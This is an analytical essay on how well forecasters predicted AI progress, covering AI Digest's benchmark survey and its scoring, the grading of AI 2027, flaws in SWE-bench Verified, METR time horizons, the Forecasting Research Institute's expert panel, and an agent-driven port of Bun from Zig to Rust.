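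The ranges were about as wide as they should have been. Across these four benchmarks and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 81% of the 80% ranges contained the result. But everyone was forecasting the same five results, so a few different outcomes could have made the whole group look overconfident. Fewer than half of respondents gave a valid range, and they may have been the more careful forecasters.

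Metaculus listed the same questions in February 2025. Its forecast of 77.3% for SWE-bench Verified was closer to the actual result than the survey's, but its forecast of 52.3% for OSWorld was further off. Each question had only a handful of forecasters, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method works better.

Respondents were much less accurate about revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the respondents' 80% ranges included that figure. An outdated starting figure explains part of this miss too, but Epoch AI calculates that most respondents would have fallen well short even with a correct one.

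### Scoring a numerical forecast

The size of a miss doesn't reflect how confident the forecaster was. Suppose two people both forecast 88% for SWE-bench Verified. One gives an 80% range of 75% to 95%, and the other gives 87% to 89%. Both miss by 7.1 points, but the second forecaster was far too confident.

The interval score, a standard measure in statistics, takes the range into account. For an 80% range, it is

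Interval score = width of the range + 10 × distance from the result to the range

The distance is zero if the result falls inside the range, and lower scores are better. The cautious forecaster's range is 20 points wide and contains 80.9%, so she scores 20. The confident forecaster scores 2 + 10 × (87 − 80.9) = 63.

The multiplier of 10 makes the rule proper, like the Brier score. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 10% chance that the result falls below her range. Raising the lower end by one point would cut her width penalty by one point but add a 10% chance of about ten extra penalty points, which cancels the gain. She therefore has no reason to give a narrower range than she believes is right.

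A full probability forecast contains more information than a range. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* used AI Digest's question, and its traders bet on six score ranges. In October 2025, they gave a 59% chance to a score of 75–85%, 31% to 85–90%, 5% to 90–100%, 3% to 70–75%, and 0.9% to each of the two lowest ranges.

One way to score this is to turn each boundary between ranges into a yes-or-no question about whether the result will fall below it, and then add up the Brier scores.

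| Boundary | Chance of a lower result | Was 80.9% lower? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.9% | No | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 1.8% | No | 0.0003 |
| 75% | 4.8% | No | 0.0023 |
| 85% | 63.8% | Yes | 0.1310 |
| 90% | 94.8% | Yes | 0.0027 |

The total is 0.136. Someone who gave each of the six ranges an equal chance would have scored 0.528. Nearly all the traders' penalty comes from the 85% boundary, because they gave a substantial chance to scores just above it.

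This method gives partial credit for forecasts close to the result. If the traders had swapped the 31% on 85–90% with the 0.9% on 60–70%, the total would have risen to 0.230, because they would have put more money far from the result. The traders also had an easier task than the survey's respondents, since most of the year had already passed when they traded.

Scores on AI Digest's leaderboard run from about −6 to 2, and higher is better. On the benchmarks, people who expected HLMI by 2030 averaged −0.014 and those who expected it later averaged 0.059, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

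Respondents who expected HLMI later forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it sooner, so the results give no reason to prefer the earlier date. This weakens an inference from the survey. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that AI is "naively" on track for HLMI in 2030, because respondents were about right on the benchmarks and their median date for HLMI was 2030.

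### How AI 2027's predictions for 2025 did

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, also contained dated predictions. Two of its authors graded those for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and concluded that the measurable ones had come true at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, events the scenario placed in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would happen about 32 months after publication, around December 2027.

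SWE-bench Verified was one of the areas where progress was slower than the scenario predicted. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The 72% starting point is close to the o3 score that AI Digest rejected for using five attempts. The number of attempts allowed can greatly affect scores, and OpenAI's codex-1 reached almost 84% with eight attempts per problem.

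OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October, about four months later than in the scenario.

The grade for METR's 80% time horizon depends on which prediction the grader uses. The graph that the group shared with the scenario is the fairer test of what readers saw, and the horizon grew at 66% of the pace it showed. That graph contained an error, so a typical curve from the group's model at the time is a fairer test of the model itself. The horizon grew at 104% of the pace that curve predicted.

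The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. The authors averaged within categories first, such as compute and revenue, and got 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Seven of the 15 were about compute, which the authors considered less important than capabilities. By autumn 2026, the group's own estimate of the pace was 70% to 90%, the range Todd quotes.

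Self-grading is most useful when outsiders can repeat it. The group published its numerical predictions and results in a spreadsheet, so anyone who prefers another method can recalculate the figure. It also disclosed the error in its graph and chose the least flattering of its averages.

The verdicts on qualitative predictions deserve less weight. The scenario predicted that agents advertised as personal assistants would "struggle to get widespread usage". The authors judged this correct, citing an OpenAI demonstration in which an agent books a trip, but gave no usage figures. They also counted as correct their prediction that companies would update their models "frequently". A reader objected that the scenario never defined "frequently" and suggested a grade between B− and B.

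AI Digest's survey has a similar problem with independence. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, helped create the survey, chose its scoring method and was in charge of resolving it. He kept his own forecasts anonymous for that reason. Three of his colleagues appeared on the leaderboard by name, in 10th, 16th and 41st place. Bias could hardly have affected the SWE-bench Verified result, which was a published score, but accepting five RE-Bench problems instead of seven was a judgement call.

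### What an SWE-bench Verified score leaves out

Every problem in SWE-bench Verified starts with an issue that somebody has already described and a programmer has already fixed. The agent doesn't have to notice the fault, decide whether it is worth fixing or ask the user what she meant. The tests check how the program behaves, so an agent can pass with code that other programmers would find hard to maintain. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* had trouble "making the leap from coding task performance to actual software engineering".

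Other benchmarks have similar gaps. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench problems give quick, clear feedback and involve little parallel work, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. METR found in a randomized trial that experienced open-source developers took longer when they could use early-2025 AI coding tools, even though benchmark scores were rising quickly at the time.

SWE-bench Verified also turned out to be a poor test of the narrower skill of fixing known faults. OpenAI had paid professional programmers to check its 500 problems before the benchmark came out. In February 2026, the company published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions, and that leading models had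 seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

That means at least 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that solved every sound problem and failed every faulty one would score at most 83.6%. The survey's median forecast of 88% may therefore have been higher than a model could reach by skill alone.

Before the audit, Epoch AI had doubted that faulty problems explained why scores stopped near 80%, because earlier analyses put the error rate between 5% and 10%. It had also found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models it had run. If that figure and the count of 82 faulty problems are both right, at most about 65 problems went unsolved, so at least 17 of the faulty ones were solved by at least one model. Those models may have guessed or remembered the expected solution, since a test that rejects some correct solutions still accepts others.

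Faulty tests lower a model's score, while seeing the answers in training raises it. These errors may partly cancel out, but nobody knows by how much. A forecaster who predicted 88% because she expected AI to be able to solve nearly all the problems could have been right about the ability but wrong about the score, while a prediction of 81% could have matched the score only because of faults in the benchmark that the forecaster didn't know about.

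AI Digest could still resolve the question easily, because it needed only the best eligible score on December 31, 2025, which was 80.9%. Stricter resolution criteria could not have solved the problem, because OpenAI published its audit almost two months after the deadline. A later, independent test of the same ability could help, such as a new set of problems that programmers wrote after the models' training ended.

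AI Digest's rules for 2026 allow Lifland to adjust or disqualify a score if there is evidence that exposure in training substantially raised it. To adjust a score, he would have to estimate what the model would have scored without the exposure. Disqualifying the score is simpler, but could leave a much weaker model's score as the official record. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI warns more generally in its 2026 AI Index that measurements of AI are becoming harder to rely on.

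### The questions for 2026

The second survey, which closed on January 25, 2026, includes questions about the Remote Labor Index, METR's time horizons, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up developers. Manifold runs matching markets for the Remote Labor Index and time-horizon questions, and their prices give both a middle value and a range. Traders set these prices, so they may differ from the survey's medians.

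The third row of the table is a personal forecast by Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the 2025 survey. She published it in early 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. None of the three forecasts has resolved.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Median | Range | Reading so far (not resolved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Remote Labor Index score (Manifold, February) | About 30% | 20% to 47% (middle half) | 15.8% |
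| Doubling time of METR's time horizon (Manifold, March) | Just under 4 months | 3.2 to 4.8 months (middle half) | 3.7 months, up to Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Longest 50% time horizon (Cotra) | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours (middle 60%) | At least 16 hours, in May |

Under the rules of Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score by Dec 31, 2026?*, a successor benchmark counts as the official one if it is comparable in scope. The final score could therefore be based on different projects from those in the current index, as happened with OSWorld.

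Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* is about the speed of growth. A trader explained the calculation on the market page. It uses only "frontier" models, meaning those that set a new record when they came out. For the latest such model, the resolver takes every record-setting model from the preceding twelve months and plots the logarithm of each horizon against its release date. The resolver then fits a straight line, and the doubling time is

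Doubling time = ln 2 / slope of the line

The line makes the answer less sensitive to one unusually high or low measurement. A simpler calculation with two points shows how doubling time relates to horizon length. The longest measured horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes when Cotra made her forecast. Reaching 24 hours would require about fivefold growth, or 2.3 doublings, which over a year means one doubling every 5.2 months. At a doubling time of 3.9 months, the horizon would instead reach about 41 hours in a year. Traders in March therefore expected faster growth than Cotra had.

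Cotra started from the long-run trend, which pointed to a little under 20 hours, and raised her forecast to 24 because growth might have sped up. The title of her next post on the subject, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, suggests she soon decided that this was still too low.

The market's twelve-month window can fall mostly in the wrong year. One trader calculated that if METR published nothing after Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, the market would resolve at 3.7 months, based on a window mostly in 2025. Another trader pointed out that METR's revised task set had raised the horizons of models from late 2025, which makes later growth look slower.

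A bigger difficulty is that METR is running out of long enough tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR gives Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours and calls measurements above that length unreliable with its current tasks. Lifland can't fit a line through "at least 16 hours" without choosing a number. If he used 16 when the true value was 32, he would leave out a doubling. Cotra's forecast has the same problem, because "at least 16 hours" would fit a true horizon of 17 hours or 70.

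The survey's question about developer speed is closer to what companies care about, but measurements of it vary widely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites a METR study that found developers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, and an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, whose average estimate was 4 times. METR thinks its figures are too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed, which people often judge badly.

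Cotra also forecast whether AI could complete whole tasks. She thought that by the end of 2026 it would probably be able to organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, including the invitations, food and budget, but not a typical wedding for 100. She was about 80% confident in each such prediction. These tasks test much more of what an assistant does than OSWorld, where the median task took a student about two minutes. But no test suite covers them, and where a trial would be too expensive, Cotra plans to rely on the judgement of friends who know current AI well.

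## The repeated expert panel and its questions on task length

The Forecasting Research Institute picks the experts for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and surveys the same people about once a month, whereas most of the people who forecast benchmark scores for AI Digest had volunteered through its newsletter or X. In April 2026, the institute asked the panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, a new model had nearly reached the length they predicted.

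### How the institute chose the panel

The institute wanted the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes four groups:

- Computer scientists: highly cited AI researchers of different ages, and authors of top-rated papers at leading conferences.
- Economists: leading figures in the field, and well-cited authors on AI and technology.
- Industry staff: people who helped build leading models or who work at heavily funded AI companies.
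- Policy researchers: staff at the institutions that lead the debate on AI policy.

It also invited the people on *Time* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of the most influential people in AI and 172 people whom other invitees had recommended. The table shows how many names the institute collected for each group and how many people had completed at least one survey by November 2025.

| Group | Names collected | Took part | Share |
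|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

The panel had 339 experts in all, so the table leaves out 59, probably those who joined on a recommendation.

Industry staff joined at less than half the rate of the other groups, so LEAP, like the AI Impacts surveys, is short of them. The institute partly corrects for this by giving each of the four fields equal weight. It also weights the answers to match the people it first invited in age, experience, gender, education, continent and employment at a top AI lab. For example, 56% of invitees had more than ten years' experience, but only 50% of participants did. Correcting for that alone would count each of these experienced participants' answers 1.12 times and everyone else's 0.88 times.

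The weights hardly change the results, but they can only correct for characteristics the institute recorded. If the busiest engineers at the leading labs declined to take part because they were building the strongest models, giving more weight to their less busy colleagues wouldn't recover what those engineers know.

LEAP also surveys members of the American public and superforecasters, most of whom had ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a US government forecasting tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) summarizes answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

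Panelists put more work into their answers than people usually do in a survey. In the first three waves, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes per wave, the median expert 44 and the median member of the public 29. Panelists also write out their reasons. The institute ties part of their reward to accuracy with a proper scoring rule, whereas AI Impacts paid everyone the same.

### What "the median expert" means

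On most numerical questions, each panelist gives a middle estimate, a lower figure that she thinks the true value has a 25% chance of falling below, and an upper figure that she thinks it has a 25% chance of exceeding. A forecast attributed to "the median expert" is the weighted median of the middle estimates, so it doesn't reflect how sure any of the experts were.

The institute calculated that 49% of the variation in experts' forecasts in the first three waves came from each expert's own uncertainty, and 51% from disagreement between experts. If "variation" here means variance, the whole group's views are spread about 1.4 times as widely as a typical expert's. The headline median doesn't show either part, and readers need both to judge how uncertain the experts are as a group.

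### The 80% time horizon at the end of 2026

The survey opened on April 20, 2026, when the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours. Panelists forecast what that figure would be by the end of the year. They also forecast the year in which AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute, and the implied doubling times use April 20 as the starting date.

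| | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Implied doubling time | 50% date for 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months | 2037 |

All three groups expected growth to slow. A Manifold trader calculated that METR's 50% horizon had doubled about every 3.7 months in the year up to Claude Opus 4.6. At that pace, the 80% horizon would have gone from 1.5 hours to a little over seven by the end of December. The panelists' answers were less than half that.

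On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This exceeded the public's forecast. The experts' median forecast was only 10% above the new record and the superforecasters' was 13% above it, with more than seven months to go. A few late respondents may have seen the result before answering, but the majority probably had not.

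The question doesn't resolve until the end of the year, so the forecasts can't be scored yet. But if the horizon kept growing from 3.1 hours at the slow pace implied by the experts' forecast, it would reach about 6.6 hours by December 31. The experts' figure of 3.4 hours would be right only if progress almost stopped or METR published few new measurements.

METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity may lead it to measure new models late or skip them entirely. A low figure at the end of December could therefore mean that METR hadn't yet measured the strongest models.

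Todd, who is on the panel, forecast 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9. This requires two doublings from the 1.5-hour baseline, or one every 4.2 months, close to the earlier trend. In October 2026 he thought his forecast was on track. He dates the three-hour result to April rather than May, perhaps because he counts from the model's release and not from METR's announcement.

### Why eight hours looked so far away

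The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile. If the horizon is 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, reaching eight hours would take only 1.2 more doublings. For that to happen in 2030, each doubling would have to take 29 to 39 months, depending on when in 2030 it happens, compared with the seven months they expected during 2026. The superforecasters' answers imply 10 to 20 months per doubling after 2026, and the public's imply more than seven years.

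Some experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, for instance because computing power or money would run short. The wording could also explain part of the delay, because tasks of eight hours "or more" include some that take days, and a model would do worse on those. METR also has few tasks that long, so a forecaster might think AI would reach the mark well before anybody could measure it.

Another possibility is that people answer the two kinds of question differently. Panelists can estimate a number of hours eight months ahead by extending the trend from the latest reading, but when asked for a year, they may simply choose one that feels reasonable for a machine that can do a day's work by itself. AI Impacts found a similar difference between asking for years and asking for probabilities. The end-of-2026 answers are probably the better guide to how panelists read METR's trend, but even those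 were too cautious.

The superforecasters expected eight-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts did. In LEAP's first three waves, they had usually expected less progress than the experts when the two groups disagreed.

### AGI, if most of the panel agrees

In the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined this as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

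- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

A footnote to the announcement describes the standard differently, as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best person in a profession is much harder to beat than someone who is better than nine colleagues in ten, so AI could meet the lower standard years before the higher one.

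Even the milder version is demanding. The system has to be good at every desk job in every sector, so falling short in one obscure occupation disqualifies it. It also has to be on sale, which rules out models that labs keep to themselves. But it may cost more than a person, and it doesn't have to do physical work. AI Impacts' HLMI question requires machines to do physical work and to cost no more than people, yet its most recent 50% date, 2042, is earlier than LEAP's central date for AGI.

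The institute asked for the AGI forecast in two steps. Panelists first estimated the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, they then estimated when. The median expert put the probability at 80%. The expert medians for timing were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

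The date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that the majority never agrees, or doesn't before 2100. Multiplying each figure by 0.8 puts it back:

| By | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

Linear interpolation between the last two rows puts the overall chance of AGI at 50% in about 2057. This is approximate because the expert with the median probability and the expert with the median date are different people. Even so, the 2050 date is conditional, and quoting it as the year by which experts think AGI is more likely than not makes their forecast seem several years earlier than it is.

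A vote gives the question a clear answer even if experts might argue for years over whether a system is good enough at law or accounting. But it also means panelists are forecasting each other's votes. AGI by this definition could exist for some time before most of them accept it, or a majority could accept it while some occupation still fails the test. The question also runs to 2100, so most of the present panelists will need to be replaced, and their replacements may judge differently.

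### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Only one question in the April survey repeated an earlier one, so it isn't yet possible to tell from LEAP whether its panelists have changed their forecast dates for AGI or for eight-hour tasks. The repeated question is about AI's effect on society by 2040. Panelists assigned probabilities to the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank inventions. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for changes as large as the rise of humans.

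Since the first survey in summer 2025, 264 experts and superforecasters had answered the question twice, so the Forecasting Research Institute could compare each person's two answers. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The most popular level among superforecasters rose from 7 to 8.

About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a point. Over the same nine months, AI exceeded several of the panel's benchmark forecasts by a wide margin. A panelist could reasonably keep her answer despite these results, because a model can do well on programming problems without changing society much. But she may also have decided in advance how important AI would be and seen no benchmark result as relevant.

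### The 23% that wasn't a probability

One of LEAP's most quoted early results came from a question with three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any software engineer, writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer, while in the slow one it is a capable assistant. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance of being the closest match and the slow one 28%.

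*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) quotes the question, which asks what percentage of LEAP panelists will, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching the general level of AI progress". The 23% was therefore a forecast of the share of panelists who would choose the scenario, not the probability that the scenario would occur. Similarly, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote doesn't think she has a 55% chance of winning.

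The critic titotal worked through the consequences and persuaded the institute to change its report. If a panelist thinks that rapid progress has probability *p*, that a share *a* of the panel will vote for "rapid" if it happens, and that a share *b* will do so if it doesn't, the share she should expect is

Expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose one panelist gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 17% to vote for it if progress is slower. Her expected share of votes for rapid progress is 0.08 + 0.153, or about 23%. A second panelist gives rapid progress a 25% chance and also expects 80% to recognise it, but expects only 4% to vote for it wrongly. Her expected share is 0.20 + 0.03, or 23%. The two panelists give the same answer even though the second thinks rapid progress is two and a half times as likely.

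As titotal pointed out, the best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. The institute uses squared error, so a panelist scores best by answering with the expected share. If it used absolute error instead, the first panelist should answer 17% and the second 4%, because those are the results they consider most likely. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. At least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the question.

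By December 2, 2025, the institute had corrected the text, and it now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that AI most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question accurately, but the answers remain ambiguous because nobody knows how many panelists gave a share of votes and how many gave a probability. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, defended the design in reply to Bouchard by arguing that people may disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, while a vote produces a number that the institute can score and reward. The AGI question can also be scored this way, and it avoids the ambiguity because it asks for the probability that more than half the panel will agree.

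Bouchard originally objected to the slow scenario. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard argued that because panelists had no slower option, they might take this much progress for granted and raise their other estimates. Murphy replied that "best matching" also covers anything slower, and that some panelists thought AI had already achieved the slow scenario.

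So far, AI has come closer to the software half of that scenario than to the robotics half. METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon suggests that AI could do half of eight-hour software tasks by spring 2026, though METR's tasks are tidier than work for a paying client. Panelists must choose one overall match, so they cannot report that progress was faster in coding than in housework.

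The institute's summaries have drawn another complaint since then. Its fifth survey asked superforecasters when AI would beat them on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment, which keeps the list of superforecasters and sells their services, objects that the institute's blog post left out much of the nuance in the full report. The question of when AI would beat superforecasters became more pressing in July 2026, when the institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on the test, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company. The question remains open because that result was a tie.

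### Who missed, and by how much

LEAP is just over a year old, but some of its forecasts have already proved wrong. In October 2026, Todd compared several of them with what happened, and the institute has reviewed one itself. The work-hours row uses Todd's figure for what "most" forecasters expected.

| Forecast | Who | Median | Result so far | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | Experts | 14% | At least 33%, in December 2025 | At least 19 points too low |
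| FrontierMath, 2030 | Experts | 75% | 94%, in September 2026 | At least 19 points too low |
| FrontierMath, 2030 | Public | 50% | 94%, in September 2026 | At least 44 points too low |
| Work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% | 1.7 points too low |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion, in July 2026 | About $10 billion too low by July |

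#### The coding benchmark

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts that panelists made between November 20 and December 20, 2025, of the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the median expert's forecast for five years later. The experts disagreed with each other and with the superforecasters, a quarter of whom expected at least 60% by 2030.

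Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025. The hard set seems to have had only 15 problems, so the difference would be just three problems. According to a comment below the institute's post, GPT-5.2 solved five of them, or 33%, and solving eight would give 53%. The benchmark's problems also change every quarter, so Todd's figure probably comes from a different model, a later run or another set of problems.

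With only 15 problems, chance has a large effect on the score. A model that solves five has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 58%, which includes Todd's number. The median expert's 14% amounted to about two solved problems. According to the same comment, each of the top four models before GPT-5.2 had solved one problem, and together they had solved three. The new result can be described as five times the score of any one of those models, or as two more problems than the four had solved together.

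The experts were too low whichever figure is right. The question resolves on the best score, so it can't come out below 33%.

#### Hours of work

The institute gave panelists a poor starting figure for the work-hours forecast, which may be why it looks like another case of excessive caution. Panelists were told that generative AI assisted 2% of US working hours in November 2024, a figure from an early version of an economics paper. A later version put the range at 1.6% to 6.6%, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* now uses the midpoint, 4.1%.

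Panelists who were told the share was 2% and forecast 4% expected it to double in about a year. The correct starting figure was 4.1%, so the rise to 5.7% was an increase of only 39%. From 4.1%, expecting the share to double would have meant forecasting 8.2%, which is too high, while adding the same two points would have given 6.1%, which is nearly right. The estimates are too rough to prove that panelists overestimated growth, but their low forecast is not evidence that they underestimated it. Their median forecast for 2030, 18% of working hours, also started from the incorrect 2%.

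#### What Todd concludes

Todd thinks that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most over the previous 18 months, that experts underestimated it less, and that only the leaders of AI companies were usually too optimistic. He estimates that what those leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months.

Three of his own five forecasts on the panel fell within his stated range, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. He expected AI to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro and 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had already reached 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. He says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast a rate between the fast and slow trends. He also says he thought in percentage points when he should have thought in ratios, where a rise from 2% to 4% is as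 large as one from 10% to 20%.

Todd is frank about his own errors, but he had publicly argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the conclusion that "almost everyone was too slow" suits him. He also agrees that forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or GDP by now.

The table is itself biased toward forecasts that were too low, because that is the only way a forecast for 2030 can be proven wrong in 2026. If the experts' 75% for FrontierMath had been far too high, no one would know yet. People who review long-range forecasts early will therefore find ones that were too slow, even if just as many others eventually prove too fast.

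The failures are also hardly separate, since the same better models lie behind most of them. If the errors on five questions have an average correlation of 0.7, the five carry about as much information as

5 / (1 + 4 × 0.7) ≈ 1.3

independent questions. LEAP's early record is therefore decent evidence of one mistake, which was to underestimate how much the models of late 2025 and 2026 would improve. It is weak evidence that the same people will underestimate the next few years.

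### The 2022 tournament

The institute has a longer record from an earlier project. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast risks to humanity and many shorter-term developments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what AI went on to do:

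| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad gives a Brier score of 0.95 on that question, close to the worst possible, and the experts' 8.6% gives 0.84. Knowing the subject helped here, though the experts were also surprised. These forecasters and LEAP's, three years apart, both expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

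Both groups were too optimistic about some other technologies, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the superforecasters' difficulty forecasting AI doesn't reflect a lack of skill on other topics.

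Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but it still didn't clearly beat the trend. This weakens the case for preferring the panel's 3.4 hours for the 80% time horizon to the roughly seven hours that METR's earlier trend implied.

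LEAP's designers hope to identify the panelists who are accurate on questions that resolve soon and give them more weight on distant ones such as AGI. This would have made little difference in the tournament, where the institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks. Those views were forecasts of catastrophes by 2100 rather than of AI's abilities, and short-term skill might carry over better to a question about 2030. The next batch of tournament questions resolves that year, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

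## What counts as finishing a task without help

"Without help" can mean that nobody intervenes after the first instruction, or only that people no longer do most of the work. Forecasting questions also differ on who may prepare the system, how many attempts it may make and who decides whether the result is good enough. The table compares six of these questions.

| | Human input after the start | Who builds the tools | Attempts allowed | Who judges quality | Reliability required | Cost limit | Settled by |
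|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment website | None | The lab | Not stated | Nobody named | Not stated | None | Feasibility |
| Ngo market | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | The market's creator | Every ten-minute task | Not stated | Demonstration |
| Remote Labor Index (Manifold's question) | None during the test | Anyone | One judged submission per project | Trained evaluators | None fixed, as the score is the share accepted | Human wages | Demonstration |
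| $1 million (Manifold's rules) | Legal formalities and hired help | Not stated | No limit | A credible report of the profit | One success | $100,000 to start | Demonstration |
| Time horizon | None | Usually METR | Averaged over runs | Mostly automatic tests, plus METR's check for cheating | 50% or 80% | Not in the definition | Demonstration |
| Automated coder | Allowed | The company | No limit | The company | Enough to be worth more than its engineers | Not stated | Adoption |

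"Tools" here means the software around a model, which gives it a browser, a memory and standing instructions. The payment website has the strictest rule on human input and almost no other rules, while the automated coder definition allows unlimited human help.

Tools and help are also hard to separate. If a second AI agent reviews the work and sends it back, the review counts as part of the tools, but the same comment from a person counts as human input. An instruction such as "never delete another agent's files" is preparation if an engineer writes it before the task starts, but help if she adds it an hour later.

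### The Bun port

A real project shows how much these differences matter. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's agents to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler catches many memory errors. The work ran from May 3 to May 14, 2026, and he published his account in July.

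Sumner ran about 50 workflows over the 11 days, with up to 64 agents at once. In a typical workflow, one agent wrote code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. The new version had to pass Bun's existing tests, which number about 60,000 on Linux and contain more than a million checks. Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted any of the tests.

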